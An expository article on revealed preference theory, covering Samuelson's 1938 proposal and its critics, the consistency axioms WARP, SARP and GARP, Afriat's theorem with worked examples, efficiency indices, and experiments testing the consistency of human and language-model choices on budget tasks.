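# Revealed preference theory and the inference from observed choice to welfare

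## Samuelson's proposal to replace utility with observed choice

In revealed preference theory, economists infer a person's preferences from their choices. Paul Samuelson, an American economist then at Harvard, began it in 1938 as a theory of how consumers respond to prices, and economists have since applied it well beyond shopping. In welfare economics, which studies whether a change leaves people better or worse off, they often also infer that the option a person chose is the better one for that person.

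A woman goes to a market with £20 and buys four loaves at £2 each and three pieces of cheese at £4 each. A list of quantities like this, one for each good, is a bundle. Her menu is the set of options open to her on that occasion, which for a consumer means every bundle she can afford. Her menu also included two loaves and four pieces of cheese, which would have cost £20 too. A record of what she bought and what else she could have bought is a piece of choice data.

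Inferring "it was better for her" from "she bought it" takes four steps. First, her choices must be consistent with a single ranking of bundles, which is always true of one purchase but may not be true of fifty. Second, a utility function must be able to represent that ranking by assigning higher numbers to higher-ranked bundles. Third, one must assume that the ranking matches her preference, meaning how she ranks the options in her own mind. The two may differ if, for example, she left the extra cheese because she wrongly thought it had gone off. Fourth, one must infer her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, from her preference. This inference can fail if she was shopping for a neighbour or wants things that harm her.

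Samuelson's 1938 paper covers only the beginning of this chain. The phrase "revealed preference", which makes the later steps easy to assume, came ten years later.

### The complaint against utility

By 1938, the economists who followed Vilfredo Pareto had given up the idea that utility measures an amount of pleasure or satisfaction, as had Hicks and Allen in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*. They used utility only to rank bundles, so a utility of 10 for one bundle and 5 for another means that the consumer ranks the first higher, not that the first is twice as good.

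This is ordinal utility theory. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, date its general acceptance to the 1930s, after work that began with Irving Fisher and Pareto in the 1890s. Its main tool was the indifference curve, a line through all the bundles that a consumer ranks equally.

Samuelson's paper, "A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour", opens with a short history of the assumptions that economists had already discarded, including the assumption that utility could be measured as a quantity. Samuelson thought they had not discarded enough. He argued that once economists had discredited utility as a psychological concept, it could explain behaviour only circularly. Wong (2006), in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, gives an older example of this circularity. In 1892, Fisher proposed to separate economics from psychology with the postulate that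 each individual acts as he desires. The economist Sweezy replied in 1934 that if the act is the only sign of the desire, the postulate amounts to "each individual acts as he acts".

Evidence was also a concern. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), most economists thought utility could not be measured, and Samuelson concluded that a science based on it had shaky empirical foundations. An ordinal ranking assumed less than a quantity of pleasure did, but it was still something in the consumer's head. Samuelson wanted a theory that contained only purchases, prices and incomes.

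Gustav Cassel, a Swedish economist, had tried something like this twenty years earlier. He proposed to start with demand functions, which give the bundle that a consumer buys at each set of prices and each income. But a demand function with no restriction on it is compatible with any purchases. Samuelson later complained, in a remark that Wong quotes, that Cassel "was never fully aware of what he was thereby assuming or denying". Utility theory did rule out some purchases, so to replace it Samuelson needed a restriction that he could state without mentioning utility.

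Samuelson arrived at the proposal through index numbers. Backhouse (2015), in *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis*, quotes his recollection of a 1936 Harvard seminar on international trade, in which Gottfried Haberler asked him how he knew that indifference curves were concave. (Economists now call these curves, which bow towards the origin, "convex".) Samuelson retorted that if they weren't, Haberler's whole theory of index numbers was worthless. An index number of this kind compares what two bundles of goods cost at the same prices, as when a statistician works out what last year's shopping would cost today. Samuelson later realised that these cost comparisons might serve almost every purpose for which economists had been using utility.

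### A condition on purchases alone

Write p0 for the prices on one occasion and x0 for the bundle the consumer buys then, and p1 and x1 for the prices and the bundle on another. The expression p0·x1 is the cost of the bundle x1 at the prices p0: multiply each quantity by its price and add up. Samuelson's condition is:

If p0·x1 ≤ p0·x0 and x1 differs from x0, then p1·x0 > p1·x1.

If a consumer buys bundle x0 when she could have afforded a different bundle x1, then whenever she buys x1, x0 must cost more than she spends. Economists now call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP. They also say that x0 is directly revealed preferred to x1 if she bought x0 when x1 was affordable. Under WARP, no two different bundles can each be directly revealed preferred to the other.

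The woman at the market could violate WARP. In the first week she bought four loaves and three cheeses for £20, when two loaves and four cheeses would have cost the same. Suppose that the next week bread drops to £1, cheese stays at £4, and she buys two loaves and four cheeses for £18. Her old bundle would now have cost £16, so she has chosen each bundle when she could afford the other, which violates WARP. If bread had instead risen to £4 and cheese fallen to £2, the same purchases would not violate WARP, because she would have spent £16 on the new bundle when the old one cost £22.

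This arithmetic uses only prices and quantities, but it is easy to read more into it. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, define the relation by exactly this comparison of costs, then add that the bundle she chose "must have been her preferred option". That step from ranking to preference does not follow from the prices and quantities. Econlib's short biography, *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, extends the inference to welfare, giving Samuelson's goal as being able to tell whether a consumer was "better off" after prices changed. This is partly excusable because economists had long used index numbers to compare standards of living, but p1·x0 > p1·x1 compares only what the two bundles cost at prices p1.

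WARP carries assumptions that a shopper might not meet. Sakai (2022), in *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference*, states two of the usual ones, that the consumer buys exactly one bundle at each combination of prices and income, and that she spends her whole income. The first assumption rules out ties, which later axioms allow. A woman who is indifferent between two bundles at the same price might take one this week and the other next week, and she would violate WARP even though nothing is wrong with her ranking.

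### What follows for demand, and what does not

The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) implies that demand depends only on relative prices and real income. If every price and a consumer's income double, she can afford exactly the same bundles as before. If she then bought a different bundle, each bundle would have been affordable when she bought the other, which would violate WARP. So she buys the same bundle as before. Utility theorists had derived the same result from maximisation.

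The more important consequence concerns what happens when a price changes and the consumer gets compensation for it. Let prices go from p0 to p1, and adjust her income so that she can just afford her old bundle, so that p1·x1 = p1·x0. Suppose she now buys something different. Since she bought x1 when x0 was affordable, WARP requires that x1 was out of reach when she bought x0, so that p0·x1 > p0·x0. Rearranged, these two facts are p1·(x1 − x0) = 0 and p0·(x1 − x0) > 0. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives:

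(p1 − p0)·(x1 − x0) < 0.

If only one price has risen, this means she does not buy more of that good. In the market example, if bread rises from £2 to £3 and the woman receives the extra £4 that her old bundle now costs, she may buy the same bundle again or buy less bread and more cheese, but she will not buy more bread.

Economists collect these responses in the Slutsky substitution matrix. Its entry for bread and cheese is the change in the quantity of bread she buys when the price of cheese rises slightly and her income rises just enough that she can still afford the old bundle. The inequality above, applied to very small price changes, implies that this matrix is negative semi-definite, meaning that multiplying it on both sides by any list of small price changes never gives a positive number. The diagonal entries, which measure how purchases of each good respond to its own price, are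 therefore never positive. As Beck notes, Samuelson derived both properties from his condition on purchases, without using a utility function.

Samuelson did not obtain symmetry. If a consumer maximises a utility function, a compensated rise in the price of cheese has the same effect on her purchases of bread as a compensated rise in the price of bread has on her purchases of cheese. This holds automatically with two goods, but WARP does not guarantee it with three or more. Symmetry allows the small trade-offs she makes around each bundle to be combined into a single ranking, and whether they can be combined is known as the problem of integrability. Without symmetry, her purchases can place A above B, B above C and C above A, even though no two of them conflict. The economist Alan Isaac, in his lecture notes, credits David Gale with settling the point in 1960 by constructing a system of demands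 that satisfied WARP but contained such a cycle.

In 1938 Samuelson wrote of integrability that he "cannot see that it is really an important problem", particularly for anyone willing to dispense with utility. This position is coherent, since a theorist with no use for a utility function need not mind if none exists. But it meant that his 1938 theory was weaker than ordinal utility theory, because it permitted patterns of purchases that no utility maximiser would produce. One could therefore in principle distinguish the two theories from a record of purchases.

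### From a replacement to an equivalent

Samuelson later dropped his hostility to utility in his published work. Isaac notes that by 1947, in *Foundations of Economic Analysis*, Samuelson was allowing that axioms about demand and axioms about preference could complement each other. The next year, in "Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference", he gave the theory its present name and used it to construct an indifference map from market behaviour.

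In rough outline, the construction for two goods starts with a bundle x0 that the consumer bought. Every other bundle she could have afforded at the time counts as below x0. Bundles she bought on other occasions when x0 was affordable count as above it, and so does any bundle with more of both goods. Her purchases don't determine how the bundles in the strip between these two regions compare with x0. Each new set of prices narrows the strip, and with enough of them it shrinks to an indifference curve, which Samuelson had hoped to do without in 1938.

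In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap over symmetry by replacing the weak axiom with a stronger one, which excludes cycles of any length. He proved that the demand functions satisfying it are exactly those of a consumer with well-behaved preferences. Samuelson welcomed the proof as the completion of "the programme begun a dozen years ago", whose aim he now described as finding everything that ordinal utility theory implies about demand. Integrability had become a real problem after all, and the weak axiom alone could not solve it. By 1953 Samuelson wrote that "in principle there is nothing to choose between the formulations" and that the choice was only a matter of convenience.

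So the theory that was to rid economics of utility ended up as another way of writing utility theory down.

### Wong's charge of inconsistency

Stanley Wong's book, first published in 1978, is the fullest attack on this history. In Wong's reading, Samuelson set himself a different problem in each of three papers. In 1938 he tried to derive the main results of ordinal utility theory without using any concept that does not correspond to something observable. In 1948 he tried to build an individual's indifference map from observations, and in 1950 he tried to find the observational equivalent of ordinal utility theory. Wong argues that Samuelson could not consistently have pursued all three aims. Constructing an indifference map presupposes a theory with preferences in it, and if that theory was acceptable, the 1938 objection to it was a mistake. And if the purpose was to free demand theory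 from utility, Samuelson had no reason to look for utility theory's exact counterpart. Houthakker's proof established the logical connection that Samuelson had set out to cut. Wong also asks how two theories can be logically equivalent when one is supposed to be observable and the other is not.

Wong goes further and denies that Samuelson solved any of the three problems. He argues that later writers such as Kenneth Arrow and Sydney Afriat did not complete Samuelson's work, because the fault lies in how Samuelson conceived the problems and better theorems would not correct it.

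The best reply on the history is Moscati's *Not a behaviorist* (2019), which examines what Samuelson wrote as a graduate student between 1936 and 1940. Moscati finds that Samuelson tried out conflicting lines of research in 1936 and 1937 but advocated the ordinal approach from about the middle of 1938. On this reading, Samuelson underwent no conversion between 1938 and 1950, and it is misleading to picture him as a young behaviourist trying to rid economics of utility. A passage that Wong quotes in *A New Theory* supports this reading. In a second article of 1938, Samuelson described his new starting point as yielding a theory that "included all the elements of the previous analysis". This was an overstatement, since symmetry was still missing, but it suggests that he did not want to discard the previous analysis.

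Samuelson published the "Note" in February 1938, some months before Moscati considers his view settled, and in it he remarked that integrability was unimportant. Beck compares that remark with Samuelson's 1950 statement that he had always sought a theory with the full empirical implications of ordinal utility theory. The two are hard to reconcile, and Samuelson did make his past views look slightly more consistent than they were. But any change in his view took months rather than a decade.

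Part of the charge also rests on faulty logic. Anyone who wants to drop a concept without losing predictions must first find out what the concept predicts, so seeking the exact observable content of utility theory is a sensible part of a plan to do without utility. The puzzle about equivalence can also be answered. Houthakker's proof shows that the two theories permit the same demand functions, which does not make utility functions observable or purchases mental.

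Wong's doubt about whether this was a new theory still stands. It was new in 1938, at least for three or more goods, because it allowed purchases that ordinal utility theory excluded. But Houthakker's axiom removed that difference, so evidence from purchases could no longer favour one theory over the other. Economists can take the result as proof that utility is dispensable or that it was harmless all along, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either reading.

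Samuelson's claim to have relied only on observables is also open to doubt. Cohen (1995), in *Samuelson's operationalist-descriptivist thesis*, argues that revealed preference and its axioms lack the operational meaning that economists claim for them, whatever their mathematical consequences. The early theorems give this argument some force, because Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out, that an observer could see the consumer's entire demand function. Nobody ever has, since the function covers what she would buy at every combination of prices and income, and she will meet only a handful of these in her life. Until Afriat's work of 1967, economists had no theorem for the finite list of purchases that an observer might really have.

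### Three things under one name

Some of the confusion about what Samuelson was doing comes from the label "revealed preference." Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference theory as a broad framework containing several sharply different theories. Beck instead distinguishes three kinds of thing the phrase can mean.

The term "revealed preference" can refer to a research programme, a claim about evidence, or a claim about what preferences are. The research programme runs from Samuelson through Houthakker and Afriat to present-day methods for fitting utility functions to choices. The claim about evidence is that economists should consider only evidence about choices, which excludes what people report about themselves and anything from psychology or neuroscience. The claim about preferences is that when an economist writes that someone prefers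 X to Y, she means only that the person would choose X in certain circumstances in which Y is available.

People can and do hold these three claims separately. An economist may both fit utility functions to supermarket data and run surveys. She may also think that preferences are states of mind and that choices are the only usable evidence of them, which Blume and Easley describe as a common way for economists to handle the tension between the two views. The claim about what preferences are is the most contested. Beck calls it a narrow behaviourism because it covers only the technical term "preference". An economist who holds it can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white, and be talking about her own mind, without contradicting her published work. Most philosophers of economics still reject the view, for reasons involving belief and causal explanation.

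Which of these an economist has in mind matters as soon as she wants to predict anything. Beck explains that economists usually estimate a utility function from a person's choices on some menus and then use it to predict what the person would choose from others. Blume and Easley point out that, on a strict reading, the ranking only redescribes the choices already on record, so consistency on the old menus permits no inference about a new one. A forecast needs something that carries over from one purchase to the next. The behaviourist's definition provides this because it refers to what the person *would* choose. But that pattern of choice extends far beyond any list of purchases, so the list becomes evidence for it, as it would be for a state of mind.

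For the woman at the market, the behaviourist definition means that one of the four steps needs no separate justification. If preferring the bundle with more bread is just a disposition to choose it, there is no further state of mind for the ranking to misrepresent. But the step to welfare becomes harder to justify. One reason to think people are better off with what they prefer is that they have some view of what is good for them, and a disposition to buy bread need not include such a view.

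## The consistency axioms and the utility function built from choices

Economists have worked out mathematically when a person's choices fit a single ranking and when a utility function can represent that ranking. Their answers rest on three consistency axioms: WARP, the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP) and the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Each axiom applies to a record of what a person bought and what else she could have afforded, and none refers to her state of mind.

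### Direct and indirect comparisons

Bundle x is indirectly revealed preferred to bundle y if a chain of direct comparisons leads from x to y. In each comparison, the person chose one bundle when the other was available. For example, she might have chosen x when z was available and, on another day, chosen z when y was available. The chain lets an economist compare x and y even if they were never on the same menu. But as Zheng (2020) explains in *Revealed Preference*, the inference depends on her preferences being transitive, meaning that if she prefers x to z and z to y, she also prefers x to y.

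WARP forbids only contradictions between two bundles, where the consumer chose each when the other was available. SARP also forbids contradictions that run through a chain of choices. If x is revealed preferred to y, directly or indirectly, then y must not be revealed preferred to x in either way. Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that with only two goods, any purchases that violate SARP also violate WARP. With three goods, purchases can violate SARP without violating WARP, as in an example of Zheng's. The table gives the cost of three bundles at three sets of prices, with the bundle she bought in bold.

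| Prices | X = (3, 1, 4) | Y = (4, 4, 3) | Z = (2, 5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 10) | **46** | 46 | 47 |
| (1, 1, 5) | 24 | **23** | 22 |
| (4, 3, 6) | 39 | 46 | **41** |

A consumer buys X when Y is affordable, Y when Z is affordable, and Z when X is affordable. No two of these purchases conflict, so the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) holds. But no ranking can place X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so the strong axiom (SARP) fails.

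Houthakker introduced SARP, the stronger axiom, in 1950. A demand function satisfies it exactly when well-behaved preferences could have generated that function. "Well-behaved" means that the consumer can rank all bundles, prefers more to less, likes mixtures at least as much as extremes, and has a ranking with no sudden jumps. Such a consumer satisfies SARP because a cycle would mean that she preferred a bundle to itself. The converse is harder to prove, and Zheng sketches the reasoning behind a later and more general proof by Marcel Richter. The theorist ranks x above y whenever x is revealed preferred to y, directly or indirectly. Because SARP holds, this never ranks a pair both ways. Each bundle she bought then ranks above everything else she could have afforded at the time, so the ranking rationalises her purchases. Some pairs remain unranked because no chain connects them, and the theorist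 can rank these in any way that does not create a cycle.

GARP is a version of SARP that allows ties, so it permits a woman to alternate between two equally priced bundles that she likes equally. Under GARP, if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or indirectly, then x must not have cost strictly less than y when she bought y. If x had cost less, she could have bought x and a little more of something else, so indifference would not explain why she bought y. Equivalently, as *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) puts it, a violation is a cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one comparison is strict.

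GARP depends on the assumption that the consumer would always like a little more of something. Without it, no purchases could conflict with utility maximisation because, as Isaac notes, a person who was indifferent between all bundles could buy anything and still be maximising her utility.

### Choices from short menus

People often choose from a short list of options rather than among bundles on a budget, as when a diner picks from five dishes or a patient from three treatments. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow extended WARP to choices from any finite menu, which made SARP redundant for such choices.

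Suppose a woman picks A over B, B over C and C over A when she sees only two options at a time. No two of these choices conflict. If she is then offered all three and picks A, she violates WARP, because she earlier chose C when A was available. Picking B or C also violates WARP. A consumer's budget never offers just those three bundles, which is why a cycle can go undetected in shopping data. Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that if WARP holds on every menu of two or three options, SARP follows.

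Sen also separated two properties that together are equivalent to WARP on finite menus. Property alpha requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. If a diner chooses soup from a menu of soup, salad and fish, she must still choose soup when the kitchen runs out of fish. Property beta requires that if she would take either of two options from a menu, then after more options are added she would still take either one or would take neither. If she would take either soup or salad when only those two are offered, she violates beta if she would still take the soup but not the salad once fish is added.

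A single complete and transitive ranking rationalises a person's choices from all finite menus if and only if those choices satisfy alpha and beta. If the person always picks exactly one option, alpha is enough, because beta only applies when a person picks more than one option from a menu. Sen later argued that sensible people can violate alpha.

Sen also had doubts about Arrow's extension. According to Isaac, Sen thought the extension natural if WARP is a principle of rationality, because a principle that holds for budgets should hold for other menus too. If WARP is a hypothesis about how people behave, economists have more reason to limit its scope, but then the proper scope seems to be the finite set of observed choices. Sen remarked that economists seldom tested the axioms on such observations.

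### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat had published the theorem that made such tests possible in 1967. Unlike Houthakker's, it applies to any finite list of purchases. Write x_t for the bundle the consumer bought on occasion t and p_t for the prices she faced. The following four statements are equivalent:

1. Some utility function rationalises the purchases, and under that function there is always a slightly different bundle that she would like better.
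2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers u_t and λ_t for each purchase, with every λ_t positive, such that for every pair of purchases s and t: u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).
4. A continuous, concave utility function that rises with the quantity of goods rationalises the purchases.

The third statement contains the Afriat inequalities. Here u_t is the utility of the bundle she bought on occasion t, and λ_t is the extra utility that one more pound would have given her then. The expression p_t·(x_s − x_t) is how much more x_s would have cost than x_t at the prices p_t, and multiplying it by λ_t converts that money into utility. A utility function is concave if its graph never rises above a straight line that touches it, so extrapolating from x_t in a straight line never understates the utility of another bundle. Therefore u_s can be no larger than the right-hand side.

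Once an economist has found numbers that satisfy the inequalities, she can write down a utility function directly:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t).

Each purchase contributes one linear piece, and the utility of a bundle is the value of the lowest piece there. Isaac proves in two steps that this function rationalises the purchases. First, the Afriat inequalities guarantee that at x_s no other piece lies below the piece from purchase s, so U(x_s) = u_s. Second, any other bundle x she could have afforded on occasion s cost no more than x_s, so p_s·(x − x_s) is zero or negative, and the piece from purchase s is at most u_s at x. U(x) is the lowest piece at x, so it is also at most u_s, which means that no bundle she could have afforded has a higher utility than the one she bought.

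### Two utility functions for one set of purchases

Suppose a woman buys A = (2, 2), two units of each good, when prices are (1, 1), spending 4. At prices (1, 2) she buys B = (3, 0), spending 3. At the first prices B would have cost 3, so A is directly revealed preferred to B. At the second prices A would have cost 6, more than she spent, so B is not revealed preferred to A, and her purchases satisfy GARP.

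At the first prices B costs 1 less than A, and at the second prices A costs 3 more than B, so the Afriat inequalities are:

u_B ≤ u_A − λ_A

u_A ≤ u_B + 3λ_B

In other words, the difference u_A − u_B must be at least λ_A and at most 3λ_B. The numbers u_A = 1, u_B = 0, λ_A = 1 and λ_B = 1 satisfy both conditions. The piece from the first purchase is 1 + (x1 + x2 − 4), or x1 + x2 − 3, and the piece from the second is x1 + 2x2 − 3. The utility function is:

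U(x) = min{x1 + x2 − 3, x1 + 2x2 − 3}.

Now change λ_B to 0.5 and leave the other numbers alone. The upper limit on u_A − u_B falls from 3 to 1.5, which is still more than 1, so the inequalities hold. This gives a second function:

V(x) = min{x1 + x2 − 3, 0.5(x1 + 2x2 − 3)}.

Both functions assign 1 to A and 0 to B, and both rationalise the two purchases. But the bundle (4.5, 0) has utility 1.5 under U and 0.75 under V, so U ranks it above A and V ranks it below.

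Under U, a unit of the first good is always worth the same as a unit of the second. Under V, this is true only of the first three units of the first good, and each further unit is worth half as much. The woman never bought more than three units of the first good, and her purchases do not determine what a fourth would be worth to her. She also could not have afforded (4.5, 0) on either occasion. Offering her a choice between (4.5, 0) and (2, 2) would settle that comparison, but countless others would remain unsettled.

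U and V represent different rankings and give different forecasts, so they differ in more than the size of their utility numbers, which has no meaning. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, therefore recommends estimating the whole set of utility functions that fit the data instead of a single best one.

He also points out that, by the theorem, if any utility function of the kind in the first statement rationalises a list of purchases, then a continuous, concave and increasing one does too. No finite list can therefore show that a consumer's utility lacks these properties. Economists use concavity to represent a taste for variety, but Afriat's function is concave whether or not the consumer has such a taste.

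The theorem is practical because computers can check its conditions quickly. Testing GARP on N purchases takes on the order of N³ steps, or about 15,000 for 25 purchases. Another test is to search for the Afriat numbers by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. For 25 purchases, this involves 50 unknowns and about 600 inequalities.

### Measuring how far purchases are from consistent

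GARP either holds or fails, and one slip in fifty purchases is enough to make it fail. Economists therefore also want to know how serious a failure is.

Suppose that a man buys the bundle (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and the bundle (2, 1) at prices (2, 1). Each time, he buys more of the more expensive good and spends 5, when the other bundle would have cost 4. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so his choices violate WARP, SARP and GARP, and no increasing utility function rationalises them.

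Afriat's measure, the critical cost efficiency index, ignores comparisons in which the rejected bundle cost nearly as much as the chosen one. For a number e between 0 and 1, x counts as revealed preferred to y only if y would have cost at most e times what the person spent on x. The index is the largest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. With e = 0.9, the man's limit is 4.50 on each occasion, and the rejected bundle cost only 4, so the conflict remains. With e = 0.8, the limit is exactly 4 and both comparisons become ties, which GARP allows, so his index is 0.8. There is then a utility function under which each bundle he bought was at least as good as any bundle costing up to 80 per cent of what he spent.

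*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a technical flaw in the index, which can equal 1 even though GARP fails if one of the comparisons is an exact tie in cost. For example, the two purchases by the woman at the market violated both WARP and GARP when bread fell to £1. But both bundles cost £20 in the first week, so any e below 1, even 0.999, removes that comparison and the conflict with it, and her index is 1. The three-good cycle in Zheng's table also has an index of 1, because X and Y both cost 46 at the first prices.

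Andrews proves that the problem almost never arises if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and the person spends her whole budget, since exact ties then have probability zero. Another solution is a money pump index, which measures how much a trader could in principle extract from someone with inconsistent choices. He could buy two loaves and four cheeses for £20 at the first week's prices and sell them to the woman for £18 at the second week's. He could also buy her other bundle for £16 at the second week's prices and sell it to her for £20 at the first week's. He would gain £2 on the £38 she spends. The index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump when her choices change only slightly.

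### How hard the test is to pass

A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. If a family's income rises much faster than prices, each year's budget contains everything it could afford the year before, and no later purchase can contradict an earlier one. Isaac lists this among the weaknesses that Robert Pollak found in tests on real spending data. He also cites Wayne Shafer's result that when purchases satisfy WARP but violate SARP, exposing the violation may take a very large number of observations.

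In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of a GARP test by simulating consumers who pick a random point on each budget line. The power is the share of these simulated consumers who violate GARP.

The man who bought (1, 2) and (2, 1) had an income of 5 each time, and his two budget lines cross at (5/3, 5/3). A person facing these budgets violates GARP only if, on both lines, he chooses from the part that he could also have afforded on the other occasion. That part makes up a third of each line, so a random chooser violates GARP one time in nine. Passing such a test is poor evidence of consistency, since eight out of nine random choosers would also pass.

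More budgets make the test much stronger. Twenty-five budget lines form 300 pairs, and each pair that crosses is another chance for a contradiction. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 25 budgets, and 99.9 per cent of its random choosers violated GARP.

### Consistency scores in the Netherlands

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known large test on people. The researchers recruited 1,182 adults from the CentERpanel, an online survey panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant saw a budget line on a graph and clicked on it to choose how many points to put in each of two accounts. The computer drew the lines at random, so the relative price of points in the two accounts varied. Each account was equally likely to pay out. At the end,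 the computer selected one round at random, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in the winning account.

The mean efficiency index was 0.881 in the 2013 working-paper version, compared with 0.954 in an earlier laboratory experiment with students and staff at Berkeley, who faced 50 budget lines instead of 25. Within the Dutch sample, younger people scored 5.1 percentage points higher than older people, high-income people 3.3 points higher than low-income people, more educated people 2.6 points higher than less educated people, and men 2.4 points higher than women.

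Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth. Their main analysis covers 517 households in which the person who managed the finances had taken part and was at least 35. After adjustment for income, education, occupation and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18 per cent more wealth (15 to 19 per cent across their main specifications). Adding the household's income from earlier years barely changed the result. They conclude that the experiment measures a general decision-making ability that also affects how much wealth people accumulate.

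This is a correlation in a fairly small sample, and the estimate is imprecise. With wealth measured in euros instead of its logarithm, the relationship was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Wealth might also improve the scores, since people with savings get more practice at dividing money between accounts. Still, it is striking that scores from 25 choices on a graph are related to wealth after these adjustments, and this gives some reason to think that the index measures more than attention to the task.

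A low score has several possible causes. Choi and colleagues mention slips of the mouse, miscalculations, and simple rules people adopt because working out the best choice takes effort. They also point out that a person may maximise a utility function that depends on a factor the experimenter cannot see. If that factor changes between rounds, her choices can violate GARP even though each was best for her at the time. An inconsistent record therefore does not establish that any choice in it was a mistake.

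### Language models on the same tasks

In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave these tasks in text to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the large language model then behind ChatGPT. They used 25 budgets in each of four settings: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for itself or for someone else, and meat or tomatoes. They repeated each set 100 times, and the mean index was between 0.997 and 0.999. They also ran the experiment on 347 people in the United States, and those given this version averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

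The result depended on how the task was presented. The original instructions gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues reversed this to "Y points = 1 unit", leaving every budget unchanged, the model's mean index fell to 0.901 for risk, 0.884 for time, 0.894 for food and 0.698 for sharing money. Its scores also fell, to between 0.780 and 0.908, when it had to pick from 11 listed options instead of naming any allocation. People's scores fell too, but by less.

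The consistency of later models depended less on how the questions were presented. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four models released in 2024 and early 2025. In the standard version, each model answered one question at a time and could see its earlier answers. In one variation it received all 25 questions in a single prompt, and in another it picked from 21 listed options. The table gives the mean index for each version.

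| Model | Task | Standard | Single prompt | Listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | Sharing | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sharing | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sharing | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
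| Qwen2.5-7B | Sharing | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The two larger models were almost perfectly consistent in every version, while the two small ones, with about eight and seven billion parameters, did worse when the format changed. Wang and colleagues also told the models to act as people of various ages, backgrounds and occupations, which did not significantly affect consistency. Andrews, however, cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

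These budget tasks all involve only two goods, so they could not have detected a long cycle like the one in Zheng's table. Andrews makes a related criticism of the 2023 experiment and suggests that richer tests are easier to run on language models than on people because a model can answer thousands of questions cheaply.

Studies from 2026 have mostly used other kinds of choice, and their results seem at first to conflict. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, choose between pairs of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. A utility function fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the rest on average, and never less than 88.9 per cent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that choices between investment portfolios were highly transitive and that every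 model it covered preferred more to less.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a given person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If she would pay £200 for one flight and £150 for another, £50 should be just enough to compensate her for taking the second instead of the first. The models' answers departed widely from this rule, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can summarise them faithfully.

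These findings are compatible. Pairwise choices test only whether a model ranks options consistently, and a model can do that even if its estimates of the gaps between them are unreliable. Ford and colleagues also used a different task, asking for judgments about somebody else's preferences. GARP too tests only the ranking, so a perfect efficiency index would not show that a model's statements about amounts of money are consistent.

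### What a perfect score leaves open

In "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" (1962), Gary Becker asked what would happen if households did not maximise anything. He imagined many households choosing at random along their budget lines, so that their average purchase lies at the middle of the line. When the price of bread rises, the line pivots and its middle moves towards less bread. The households together therefore buy less bread, just as they would if each had weighed the new price.

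At the middle of the budget line, a household with income m spends half of it on each good, and so buys m/(2p1) of the first and m/(2p2) of the second. A consumer who maximises the utility function x1·x2 buys the same quantities. The average purchases of Becker's households therefore satisfy GARP, even though nearly every individual household would violate it over 25 budgets. The utility function that rationalises the averages does not describe any household's preferences.

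An individual can get a perfect score in the same way. Someone who always splits her money equally because she finds the task tedious makes the same choices as someone who carefully maximises x1·x2. Choi and colleagues concede that people may be consistent because they use a simple rule to cope with a hard problem, and that the ranking revealed by their choices may then differ from their true ranking.

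Chen and colleagues worried that GPT-3.5 might be following an equally mechanical rule, so they checked that it bought less of a good when its price rose. Splitting the budget equally would also pass that check. Their estimates do suggest that GPT-3.5 was not splitting its budget equally, because it moved spending towards the cheaper good. But this rules out only one simple rule, and they acknowledge that they did not investigate how the model arrived at its choices. The drop in its scores when they reworded the prices is better evidence of how it chose than its near-perfect scores were. A model that chose from a stable ranking of bundles and interpreted the prices correctly would have chosen the same bundles under either wording.

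Choices can also be consistent but plainly bad. A participant in the Dutch experiment who put every point into the blue account would have had a consistency index of 1, because her choices would have maximised her blue points. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue was more expensive, she could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing red. Only 29 of the 1,182 participants did something close to this.

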